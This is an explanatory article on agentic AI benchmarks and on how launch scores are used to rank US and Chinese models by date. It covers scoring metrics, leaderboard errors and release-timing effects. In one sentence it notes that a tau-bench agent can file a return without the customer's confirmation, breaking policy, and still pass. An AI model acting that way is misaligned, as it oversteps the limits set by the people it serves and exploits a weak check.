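# Comparing frontier AI models across countries and release dates with agentic benchmarks

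## What browsing and tool-use benchmarks test, and how they came to rank countries

An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI model can solve only by acting over many steps with tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a command line. In one benchmark, the model must find an obscure fact on the web. In others, it handles customer-service requests or repairs a faulty program. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and since 2025 government institutes, research groups and journalists have used such results to compare countries, nearly always the United States and China. They usually compare each country's frontier, which is the best result that any of its models has reached by a given date, and ask how many months separate the two.

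### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a mailbox or run a program. During a test, the software around the model (the harness) gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. The model and harness together make an agent.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark usually called Toolathlon, includes a task that illustrates the loop. To mark programming homework, the agent must find the students' submissions in an email inbox, run each Python file, and enter a 10 in the course software Canvas if the file is correct or a 0 if it is not. If a student submitted more than once, the latest version counts.

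The harness first sends the model this instruction with a list of the available tools. The model outputs a request in a set format, for example to search the inbox for "homework2". The harness runs the search on a working mail server, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back. The model then makes its next request, and the loop continues as it downloads an attachment, runs it, looks up the student's ID and enters the grade. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit, and a script then compares the final state of the software with the correct one. An agent that graded a student's first submission instead of the latest can fail the whole task, even if its other steps were sensible.

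Besides carrying messages, the harness that Li and colleagues built handles failed tool calls, tool output too long to fit in the model's context, and the history of earlier steps. It also supplies web search and a Python interpreter. Another harness might do any of this better or worse with the same model, so a score always reflects the model and harness together.

### How an attempt becomes a score

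On most of these benchmarks each task ends in a pass or a fail, and the headline score is the share of tasks passed. But the same agent can pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon, since a model picks its words partly at random. Much then depends on how the evaluator treats repeated attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Evaluators can then report any of these, averaged over all tasks:

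- the average success rate, c/n;
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k);
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, C(c, k)/C(n, k).

The same set of attempts can produce very different scores depending on the metric. If an agent succeeds in four of eight attempts, its average is 50%. For k = 2, there are 28 ways to choose two of the eight attempts. Six of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%. Another six contain only successes, so pass^2 is 6/28, or 21%.

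Pass@k makes sense where a reliable check can identify a successful attempt, as tests do for computer code. Pass^k is more informative for customer service, where a customer who calls an airline gets one attempt. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on average, but only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. Scoring a single attempt per task gives the same expected value as averaging several runs, with more random error. Comparing one country's best-of-several score with another's single-attempt score creates a gap that comes from the scoring rule.

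### BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp, the most prominent browsing benchmark, in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that do not change over time. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) reports that human writers started with a fact and built a question that made it hard to find but easy to check.

In an invented example, a writer starts from a ferry, the *Marit Holm*, and collects facts that together fit no other ship. The writer then asks, "Which 1960s ferry came from a shipyard that is now a concert hall, served one island for under four years, and had a captain who later published a cookbook?"

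Search engines don't index ferries by their captains' cookbooks, so an agent has to search indirectly. It could look for shipyards that became concert halls, find the ferries each one launched, rule out those with long careers, and then search for the captains of the rest. Or it could start from cookbooks by sailors. Most of these routes fail, and the agent has to abandon them and try others. Once it has the name *Marit Holm*, it can confirm every clue with a handful of searches.

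To make sure the questions were hard, OpenAI's writers checked that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent all failed each one, and that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for any of five Google searches. They also aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes.

Another language model grades the agent by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a variant with a fixed collection of documents, uses the same method. The original dataset contains only questions and answers, not the supporting web pages, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer found through careful search.

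A question written backwards from its answer is certain to have an answer, but it may have more than one, because the writer cannot check every possibility. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese-language set, the same way and discarded 115 of 404 difficult candidate questions because more than one answer could fit.

BrowseComp rewards persistence, some of which can come from the harness. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, tested a simple open-source agent that wrote one search query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It solved none of 60 BrowseComp questions. They then rebuilt the agent to break each question into parts, search repeatedly and plan new searches from what it had found, and it solved 10%. OpenAI likened BrowseComp to a programming competition, a useful but incomplete test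 of a programmer. Even so, it is widely used for browsing agents, according to *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026).

### Tool-use benchmarks

τ-bench, from the customer-service software company Sierra, puts two language models in conversation. One plays a customer from a hidden script. The other is the agent under test, with a policy document and tools that read and change a database. In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for their cheapest versions, and if only one of these is possible, wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the final database matches the single correct outcome and its messages contained the required sums. Yao and colleagues point out a gap in this check: an agent that files the return without asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy and can still pass.

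*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives both the agent and the simulated customer tools. In its telecom tasks, the fault may be in the customer's phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through a fix such as turning off airplane mode. Success rates fell by about 20 points when agents had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds live voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. It also corrects errors in the older retail, airline and telecom tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections come from slightly different tests.

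Two other benchmarks cover work across connected software services, but they grade different things. Both draw mainly on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) grades the final written answer. Each task lists the factual claims a correct answer should contain, and a judge model scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. An answer with three of four claims right passes, but if one of those three is only half right, the average drops to 0.625 and the answer fails. A given agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points across three judge models.

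Toolathlon uses scripts to check what the agent did to the software, which Li and colleagues consider far more reliable than a model's judgement. Bandi and colleagues argue that hand-written checks are expensive and keep such benchmarks too small for sound statistics. Both have a point, and the second is consistent with the benchmarks' sizes, since Toolathlon has 108 tasks and MCP-Atlas has 1,000.

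Terminal-Bench tests agents at a command line, where they might train a model or debug a server by typing commands. Each task has an instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark changes often. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. That left 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. In the team's numbering, a new first digit means evaluators must rerun their agents, so a Terminal-Bench score is hard to interpret without its version number.

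SWE-bench tests software repair. The agent receives a program's entire code and a real report of a fault or missing feature, and has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 past code changes in 12 Python projects and kept about one in forty, each with at least one test that failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it. Developers often quote results on a smaller selection, SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) found that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro leaves out such trivial edits, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. It also includes code bought from start-ups and keeps a further 858 tasks private to test for overfitting.

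The number of tasks sets how far one success moves the result of a single run:

| Benchmark | Tasks | One task, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 0.08 | InfoQ |
| τ-bench, retail | 115 | 0.87 | Yao and colleagues |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 2.00 | Yao and colleagues |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 114 | 0.88 | Barres and colleagues |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 0.10 | Bandi and colleagues |
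| Toolathlon | 108 | 0.93 | Li and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 1.12 | *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | 1.35 | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 1.52 | Snorkel AI |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 0.04 | Jimenez and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.20 | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 0.14 | Deng and colleagues |

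### Who turned the scores into a ranking of countries

None of these benchmarks began as a comparison between countries. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested only American models. A year later, Yao and colleagues tested twelve models, all American or French. OpenAI first ran BrowseComp on its own systems. By 2026, MCP-Atlas included twenty models from four American and two Chinese developers.

Developers are still the main source of scores, and they benefit when their own models score well. Some also write or fund the tests. OpenAI wrote BrowseComp, and OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai and others gave grants for the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard.

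Government comparisons began with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mandates federal evaluation of foreign AI systems, and under it CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as CADE reported in *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. By May 2026 CAISI was drawing separate lines for the best "U.S." and "PRC" (People's Republic of China) models and estimating a gap of about eight months between them.

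CAISI names its harness and token budgets and commits to its benchmarks in advance, which makes its work easier to check than most launch announcements. But it is part of one of the two governments competing in AI, and its leadership has been unstable. According to a letter from Congressman Ro Khanna (2026), one head left after four days in April and the next resigned in July.

Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), joined it in testing Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on offensive cyber tasks. The model trailed the American frontier by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Outside government, the research organisation Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis publish running comparisons. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page uses data from the benchmark's public leaderboard and lists only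 the best-scoring harness for each model version. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists each score with the cost, tokens and time per task.

The press draws the broadest conclusions. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone. Its opening evidence was Kimi's first place in Arena's front-end coding tests, a launch-week ranking from one evaluator that covers only one kind of programming.

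### What a model's "country" means

In these comparisons, a model's country is where its developer is based. CAISI, for example, called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from a "PRC-based developer" at its release. The label doesn't depend on where the model runs or on the hardware or software used to run it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on American-designed chips in the cloud. In the first results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 ran in Claude Code, the harness made by its American rival Anthropic, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each ran in their own developer's harness.

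The country label also doesn't show where a model's abilities come from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation can explain how good Kimi K3 is. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports both positions. Fugu Ultra, which the article also describes, is harder to label because it uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts. A ranking by developer's country would count its score for Japan, where its developer, Sakana AI, is based.

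Most of the data cover American and Chinese models because evaluators test the models they expect at the top, and in 2026 those came from the two countries. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), "Right now, it's a U.S. versus China question." Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outside evaluators can run them without the developer's help. Other countries also have models, including Mistral's in France, Cohere's in Canada, Naver's HyperCLOVA X in South Korea and Falcon in the United Arab Emirates. None of these appears among the twenty models in MCP-Atlas or the eight in the first Terminal-Bench 3.0 results, so those tables cannot show whether they are behind or by how much.

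## Reading developers' published scores, 2025 to 2026

Developers in the United States and China have reported BrowseComp scores at model launches since 2025, so readers can use the benchmark to compare models over time. The original figures appear in launch announcements, model cards (short technical descriptions that accompany a model's files) and system cards (long reports on a model's abilities and safety). Leaderboard sites collect these figures and help readers find the announcements, but they contain copying errors and omit some models.

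Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard listed 82 systems on 28 May 2026. One row gave a score of 60.2% for "Kimi K2-Thinking-0905", a name that merges two models. Moonshot AI's model card lists 60.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 7.4% for the older K2 0905.

Leaving a model off a list can change the apparent gap between countries. In late November 2026, LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* had three Chinese models at the top, led by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 92.1%. The best American model on the list was GPT-5.6 Sol with 90.4%, 1.7 points behind. But the list did not include GPT-6 Astra, which scored 91.5% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Adding it narrows the gap to 0.6 points.

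### BrowseComp scores by date

Most of the July 2026 figures come from three launch documents: OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) and, for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The system card describes how Anthropic tested Opus 5 on BrowseComp and charts the results. The exact score, 90.8%, appears in the launch comparison shown in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Numbers that the table credits to Steel.dev or LLM Reference are those sites' copies of developers' figures and could contain the kinds of mistakes described above.

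Many of the agents used compaction, a form of context management in which the harness replaces earlier steps with a summary once the text reaches a set length. Developers give that length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write.

| Date | Country | System | Score | Stated conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | Trained by OpenAI for this type of task | Steel.dev |
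| May 2025 | China | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.9% | Search agent with a fixed workflow | Steel.dev |
| August 2025 | US | GPT-5 | 54.9% | Thinking mode, with browsing | Steel.dev |
| 6 November 2025 | China | Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | With tools | Moonshot AI |
| 5 February 2026 | US | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | Search and page fetching; compaction, up to 10M tokens | Steel.dev |
| 5 March 2026 | US | GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | "xhigh" reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
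| 5 March 2026 | US | GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3% | None listed | Steel.dev |
| 23 April 2026 | US | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | "xhigh" reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
| 23 April 2026 | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | "xhigh" reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
| 24 April 2026 | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.4% | "Think Max" setting, pass@1 | Steel.dev |
| 9 June 2026 | US | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | Best result at any effort | OpenAI |
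| 9 July 2026 | US | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | One agent | OpenAI |
| 9 July 2026 | US | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four agents in parallel | OpenAI |
| 16 July 2026 | China | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Maximum effort; compaction at 300K tokens | Moonshot AI |
| 16 July 2026 | China | Kimi K3 | 90.4% | Maximum effort; 1M-token window, no context management | Moonshot AI |
| 24 July 2026 | US | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Search, page fetching and code; compaction at 200K, budgets up to 10M tokens | *Claude Debuts Another Opus*; Anthropic |
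| 24 July 2026 | US | Claude Opus 5, ten agents | 93.6% | Pre-release configuration, 1M tokens per agent | Anthropic |
| Autumn 2026 | US | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Best result at any effort | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | Maximum effort; compaction at 200K tokens, at most 500 steps | LLM Reference |
| November 2026 | China | LongCat-2.5 (Meituan) | 91.9% | Meituan's own harness; at most 1,024 rounds | LLM Reference |

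Chinese models improved quickly at first. DeepSeek's model solved 8.9% of the questions in May 2025, and six months later K2 Thinking solved 60.2%, 5.3 points more than GPT-5. Moonshot compared K2 Thinking with only two American models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its model card does not show that K2 Thinking led every American system of the time. American models were well ahead again by the spring of 2026. Since July, all scores achieved without a team of agents have been between 90.4% and 92.1%, with models from both countries in that range.

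The BrowseComp comparison lacks the newest American models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, reports results on WANDR, a different search test, but not on BrowseComp. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Google's Gemini 4 appears near the top of LLM Reference's list, but the list missed GPT-6 Astra's score, so this is only weak evidence that they have no scores. K3.1 Pro and LongCat-2.5 therefore lead GPT-6 Astra, but their BrowseComp scores don't show how they compare with Fable 5.2.

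### The 78 days between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

A table like this can be used to calculate a lag in months. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.4% on its release on 24 April 2026. The first American model in the table to do at least as well was Claude Opus 4.6, with 83.7% on 5 February. The lag is therefore 78 days, or about 2.6 months. This backward-looking lag measures how long ago the leading country had a model as good as the follower's.

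The calculation is correct for these two scores, but the scores depend on how each model was tested and reported. Opus 4.6 could use up to ten million tokens on a question. For V4 Pro, Steel.dev lists the effort setting and pass@1 scoring but no token limit, so the two models may have had very different budgets. The 83.7% figure was also revised, and Steel.dev links it to Anthropic's page about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

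V4 Pro may not have been the first Chinese model to reach this level. Steel.dev lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 86.3%, a result from a group of agents that Moonshot calls Agent Swarm. If results from such groups count and K2.6 came out before 24 April, a Chinese model matched Opus 4.6 in less than 78 days.

The lag also depends on the score at which one measures it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 89.3% on 5 March, and the first Chinese model in the table to reach that score was Kimi K3 on 16 July, 133 days (4.4 months) later. When V4 Pro came out, it was one point behind GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, both released the day before. An analyst could make the gap look small or large by choosing which of the two to compare it with. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro came from a wider set of tests.

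The 78 days is the time one Chinese model took to match an American score on one browsing test, so it is a poor basis for claiming that China as a whole is 2.6 months behind.

### Two published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI wrote in its July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had set a record of 92.2% on BrowseComp. In the results table on the same page, Sol has 90.4%, and the 92.2% is the score for Sol Ultra. The Ultra setting runs four agents in parallel on a task by default, using more tokens to get better and faster results.

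Kimi K3 came out a week later with a score of 91.2%. That is 0.8 points above Sol's 90.4%, or about 10 of the 1,266 questions, and 1 point below the 92.2% score, or about 13 questions. When Moonshot turned off context management, K3 scored 90.4%, the same as Sol. These comparisons don't account for chance.

Sol's 90.4% is the better figure for comparing models because it comes from one agent, and Moonshot used it in its own table. It is harder to decide whether K3's matching figure is 91.2% or 90.4%, because OpenAI does not say in its footnotes how Sol handled a full context. Depending on which figure is used, K3 was slightly ahead of Sol or level with it.

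Sol Ultra belongs in a different comparison, of the best system that each country's developers can offer. That comparison should include every team of agents. Anthropic's ten-agent team of Opus 5 scored 93.6% later that month, 3.1 points more than the best single agent in the same experiment. Moonshot's launch table has no team result for K3, so comparing K3 with Sol Ultra means comparing one agent with four.

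The choice also affects the lag. If Ultra counts, an American system had passed K3's 91.2% seven days earlier. If only single agents count, K3 led, since no American model in the table had reached 91.2% by 16 July. If the comparison uses the tied scores of 90.4%, K3 was seven days behind Sol's general release, or 20 days behind the limited preview that OpenAI announced on 26 June in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

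### Whether tool-use scores show the same order

Moonshot's launch table for K3 also covers Toolathlon-Verified (a version of Toolathlon) and MCP-Atlas. Developers in both countries report scores on these two benchmarks, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has a section on each. All the scores below, including those for BrowseComp, come from Moonshot's table. The release date for Fable 5 comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

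| Model | Country | Released | BrowseComp | Toolathlon-Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July 2026 | 91.2 | 73.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 9 July 2026 | 90.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 9 June 2026 | 88.0 | 77.9 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | By 28 May 2026 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 23 April 2026 | 84.4 | 73.5 | 82.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | By 16 July 2026 | – | 59.9 | 82.6 |

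K3 is first on BrowseComp but fifth of six on Toolathlon-Verified, behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which it beats by about seven points on BrowseComp. Fable 5 leads on both tool-use benchmarks. The gap between the two Chinese models is 13.3 points on Toolathlon-Verified but only 1.6 on MCP-Atlas.

MCP-Atlas hardly separates these models. The first and last scores differ by only 2.1 points, and changing the judge model can shift one agent's score by at least that much. On the 500-task public subset that Moonshot used, K3 trails Fable 5 by two or three tasks. The Toolathlon-Verified result is better evidence that K3's lead in browsing does not extend to work across several software services, though Moonshot does not explain in its footnotes how it obtained those scores.

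Developers' tables can use different versions of the same benchmark. On Toolathlon-Verified, Moonshot reports 74.9% for Sol and 59.9% for GLM-5.2, which puts the Chinese model 15 points behind. OpenAI reports 58% for Sol on the original Toolathlon, and comparing GLM-5.2's score with that figure would make GLM-5.2 appear slightly ahead.

Scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, are also not always comparable, even though they share a name. Sol scored 18.1% in OpenAI's table and 29.7% in Moonshot's. Moonshot used only the 600 public tasks, which probably accounts for much of the difference. K3 came first in Moonshot's table with 30.8%, but that score cannot be compared directly with later American results, such as the 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Anthropic's page.

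### How Moonshot put together the Kimi K3 launch table

Moonshot's table has 35 rows. K3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. It is ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12, tied on one and behind on 22. GPT-5.6 Sol has scores on only 34 rows, and K3 is ahead of it on 19 and tied on one.

Accounts of the launch differed on how close K3 is to the leading models. Gordon (2026) made the strongest claim in the headline *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described K3 as close to the world's leading closed models. Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol, which fits the count against Fable 5 better than the count against Sol.

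Moonshot chose the five models in the other columns: Fable 5, Sol, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It left out Sol Ultra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Mythos 5 and every Google model. Mythos 5 has the same base model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions and was open only to selected partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

American companies leave out more rival models than Chinese companies do. OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 include no Chinese models. Readers who want to compare models from both countries in one launch table therefore depend largely on Chinese developers to choose the American rivals and report their scores.

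**The numbers.** Moonshot ran some of the rivals itself and copied other scores from elsewhere, sometimes within one row. Its footnotes give the details:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Run by Moonshot with compaction | Copied from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Run in Moonshot's harness, Kimi Code | Best published score in any harness, copied from three sources |
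| FrontierSWE | Run in Kimi Code | Sol run in OpenAI's Codex; others copied from the benchmark's site |
| PostTrainBench | Average of three runs in Claude Code | Fable 5 and Sol run three times; others copied |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 public tasks, at most 100 turns | Same tasks, limit and judge model |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Copied from Artificial Analysis | Copied from Artificial Analysis |

Copying a rival's best published score can be fair to the rival, whose developer knows how to get good results from it, but two scores in the same row may then come from different tests. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the choice of harness made almost no difference to K3's score. Moonshot reports 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in the harness of the official leaderboard, from which it took the American scores.

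Moonshot labels Fable 5's column "with fallback". On PostTrainBench, when Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the harness passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The score therefore describes the product customers get and may understate what Fable 5 could do without the refusals.

Some of the copied scores disagree with other published ones. Moonshot lists Fable 5 at 88.0% on BrowseComp, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table gives that score for Mythos 5, and OpenAI later listed Fable 5 at 87.4%. Moonshot may have copied the wrong model's score. K3 scores higher than Fable 5 with either figure.

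The differences on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are larger. Moonshot's launch table lists Fable 5 at 84.6%, but a later version of Moonshot's model card lists it at 88.0%, which cuts K3's lead over Fable 5 from 3.7 points to 0.3. Moonshot listed GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, while OpenAI's July page has 85.6%. It listed Opus 4.8 at 84.6%, while OpenAI has 78.9%. Moonshot's figures were too low for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 but too high for Opus 4.8, which looks more like the result of mixed sources than a consistent bias towards K3.

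Three of the 35 benchmarks are Moonshot's own, and a developer could use such tests to make its model look better. K3 did not come first on any of them. Fable 5 scored highest on the coding test, and Sol scored highest on the tests of slide decks and visual perception.

The number of rows won is a weak summary because a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of ten. Five of K3's 19 wins over Sol are by less than one point, including OfficeQA Pro, where K3 scores 63.3% and Sol 63.2%. On FrontierSWE, K3 leads by 9.9 points. Five benchmarks also count twice, once with tools and once without.

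The total also depends on the mix of subjects in the table, so including more science questions would have changed it. K3 beat Sol on six of eight coding rows and seven of the eleven agentic rows where both have scores, but lost all three rows for reasoning and knowledge.

Moonshot has since added benchmarks to the model card, including CritPt, where K3 trails both Fable 5 and Sol, and AA-LCR, where it leads both. K3 also trails both on Legal Research Bench in the version of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on Dell's model hub. The totals of 30, 19 and 12 therefore apply only to the table Moonshot published on launch day.

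## Choosing which models and which dates to compare

Developers release models weeks or months apart, so analysts nearly always compare a new model with older ones. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for 7 days, Claude Fable 5 for 37 and Claude Opus 4.8 for 49 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, too late for any comparison made at K3's launch. The comparison date an analyst picks can create or hide a lead, even if neither country's progress has sped up or slowed down. The date assigned to each model matters too, because some developers use a model internally for months before releasing it.

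### How one release changes the gap

Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025 with a higher BrowseComp score than GPT-5, which was then 91 days old. Four American releases followed within five weeks, according to Epoch AI's dates: GPT-5.1 on 13 November, Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. K2 Thinking benefited from being compared with an older model, and also from being tested on browsing, one of its stronger areas. When CAISI tested it on SWE-bench Verified in November, it solved 56.2% of the tasks, against 63.0% for GPT-5.

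Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table below uses this index to show the gap on eight days when a developer released its country's best model so far.

| Date | New release | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | 150.48 | 146.08 | 4.40 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (US) | 153.43 | 146.08 | 7.35 |
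| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (US) | 154.72 | 146.64 | 8.08 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (China) | 154.72 | 148.38 | 6.34 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (US) | 157.91 | 148.38 | 9.53 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (China) | 157.91 | 151.41 | 6.50 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (US) | 161.29 | 151.41 | 9.88 |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max (China) | 161.29 | 153.19 | 8.10 |

The gap grew by half between 20 and 23 April, from 6.50 to 9.88 points, because OpenAI released a model. An analyst who compared 5 March with 20 April would have found that the gap had shrunk by a third. The results are steadier when Chinese release days are compared with each other, and American release days likewise. The gap rose from 4.40 to 8.10 points across the Chinese release days in the table, and from 7.35 to 9.88 across the American ones. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score is about 9 to 12 points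 wide, so these gaps are rough.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, one day after GPT-5.5 came out. According to AI Central's *A week of new models*, GPT-5.5 had just raised the top result on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, another combined score, from 57 to 60. If DeepSeek had released V4 two days earlier, the model would have been three points closer to first place at release. DeepSeek's technical report compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were seven and nine weeks old, and described V4 Pro as three to six months behind the frontier.

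K3's timing was better, but its position did not last. Chan and Castillo (2026) report in *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks* that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The day after K3's launch, Axios had declared America's lead gone and mentioned in the same article that GPT 6 and Claude Opus 5 were on the way.

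American companies overtake each other in the same way. The Atlantic wrote on 9 December 2025 that OpenAI was falling behind, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days later, according to SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?*

### How often timing alone puts the follower first

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that two countries improve at the same steady rate and that the follower is always L months behind. The leader releases a model every T months, and both countries release their best model as soon as they have it.

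Measure ability in months of progress, and give the leader's latest model an ability of 0. If the follower launches u months after that model, its own model has an ability of u − L. The follower comes first on the chart only if u is greater than L. If its launch falls at a random moment in the leader's cycle, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T, so

probability that the follower comes first = (T − L)/T if L is less than T, and 0 otherwise.

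With T = 3 and L = 2, the follower takes the lead if it launches in the last month of the leader's three-month cycle, which has a probability of one third. Its lead then lasts less than a month, until the leader's next release.

That lead doesn't show which country is progressing faster, because both progress at the same rate by assumption. It could appear even while the follower is falling further behind. If L grows from 2 to 2.5 months, the follower still comes first one time in six. If the leader releases every two months instead of every three, the follower never comes first, even though its lag is unchanged.

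Launch-day comparisons also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is, on average. The leader's model is T/2 months old at a typical launch by the follower, so the visible gap averages L − T/2. In the example, that is half a month, although the true lag is two months. Comparing the countries on fixed dates, such as the first day of each month, removes this bias if both release equally often. If they don't, the average gap on a random date is L plus half the difference between the follower's release interval and the leader's. For example, if the follower releases every four months and the leader every two, the follower looks one month further behind than it is.

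Real releases are less regular, but the calculation fits the broad record. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, American developers raised the top score on Epoch AI's index at least six times, or about once every six weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Because that lag is so much longer than the time between American releases that raise the top score, a Chinese model should never rank first, and none has on that index since 2023.

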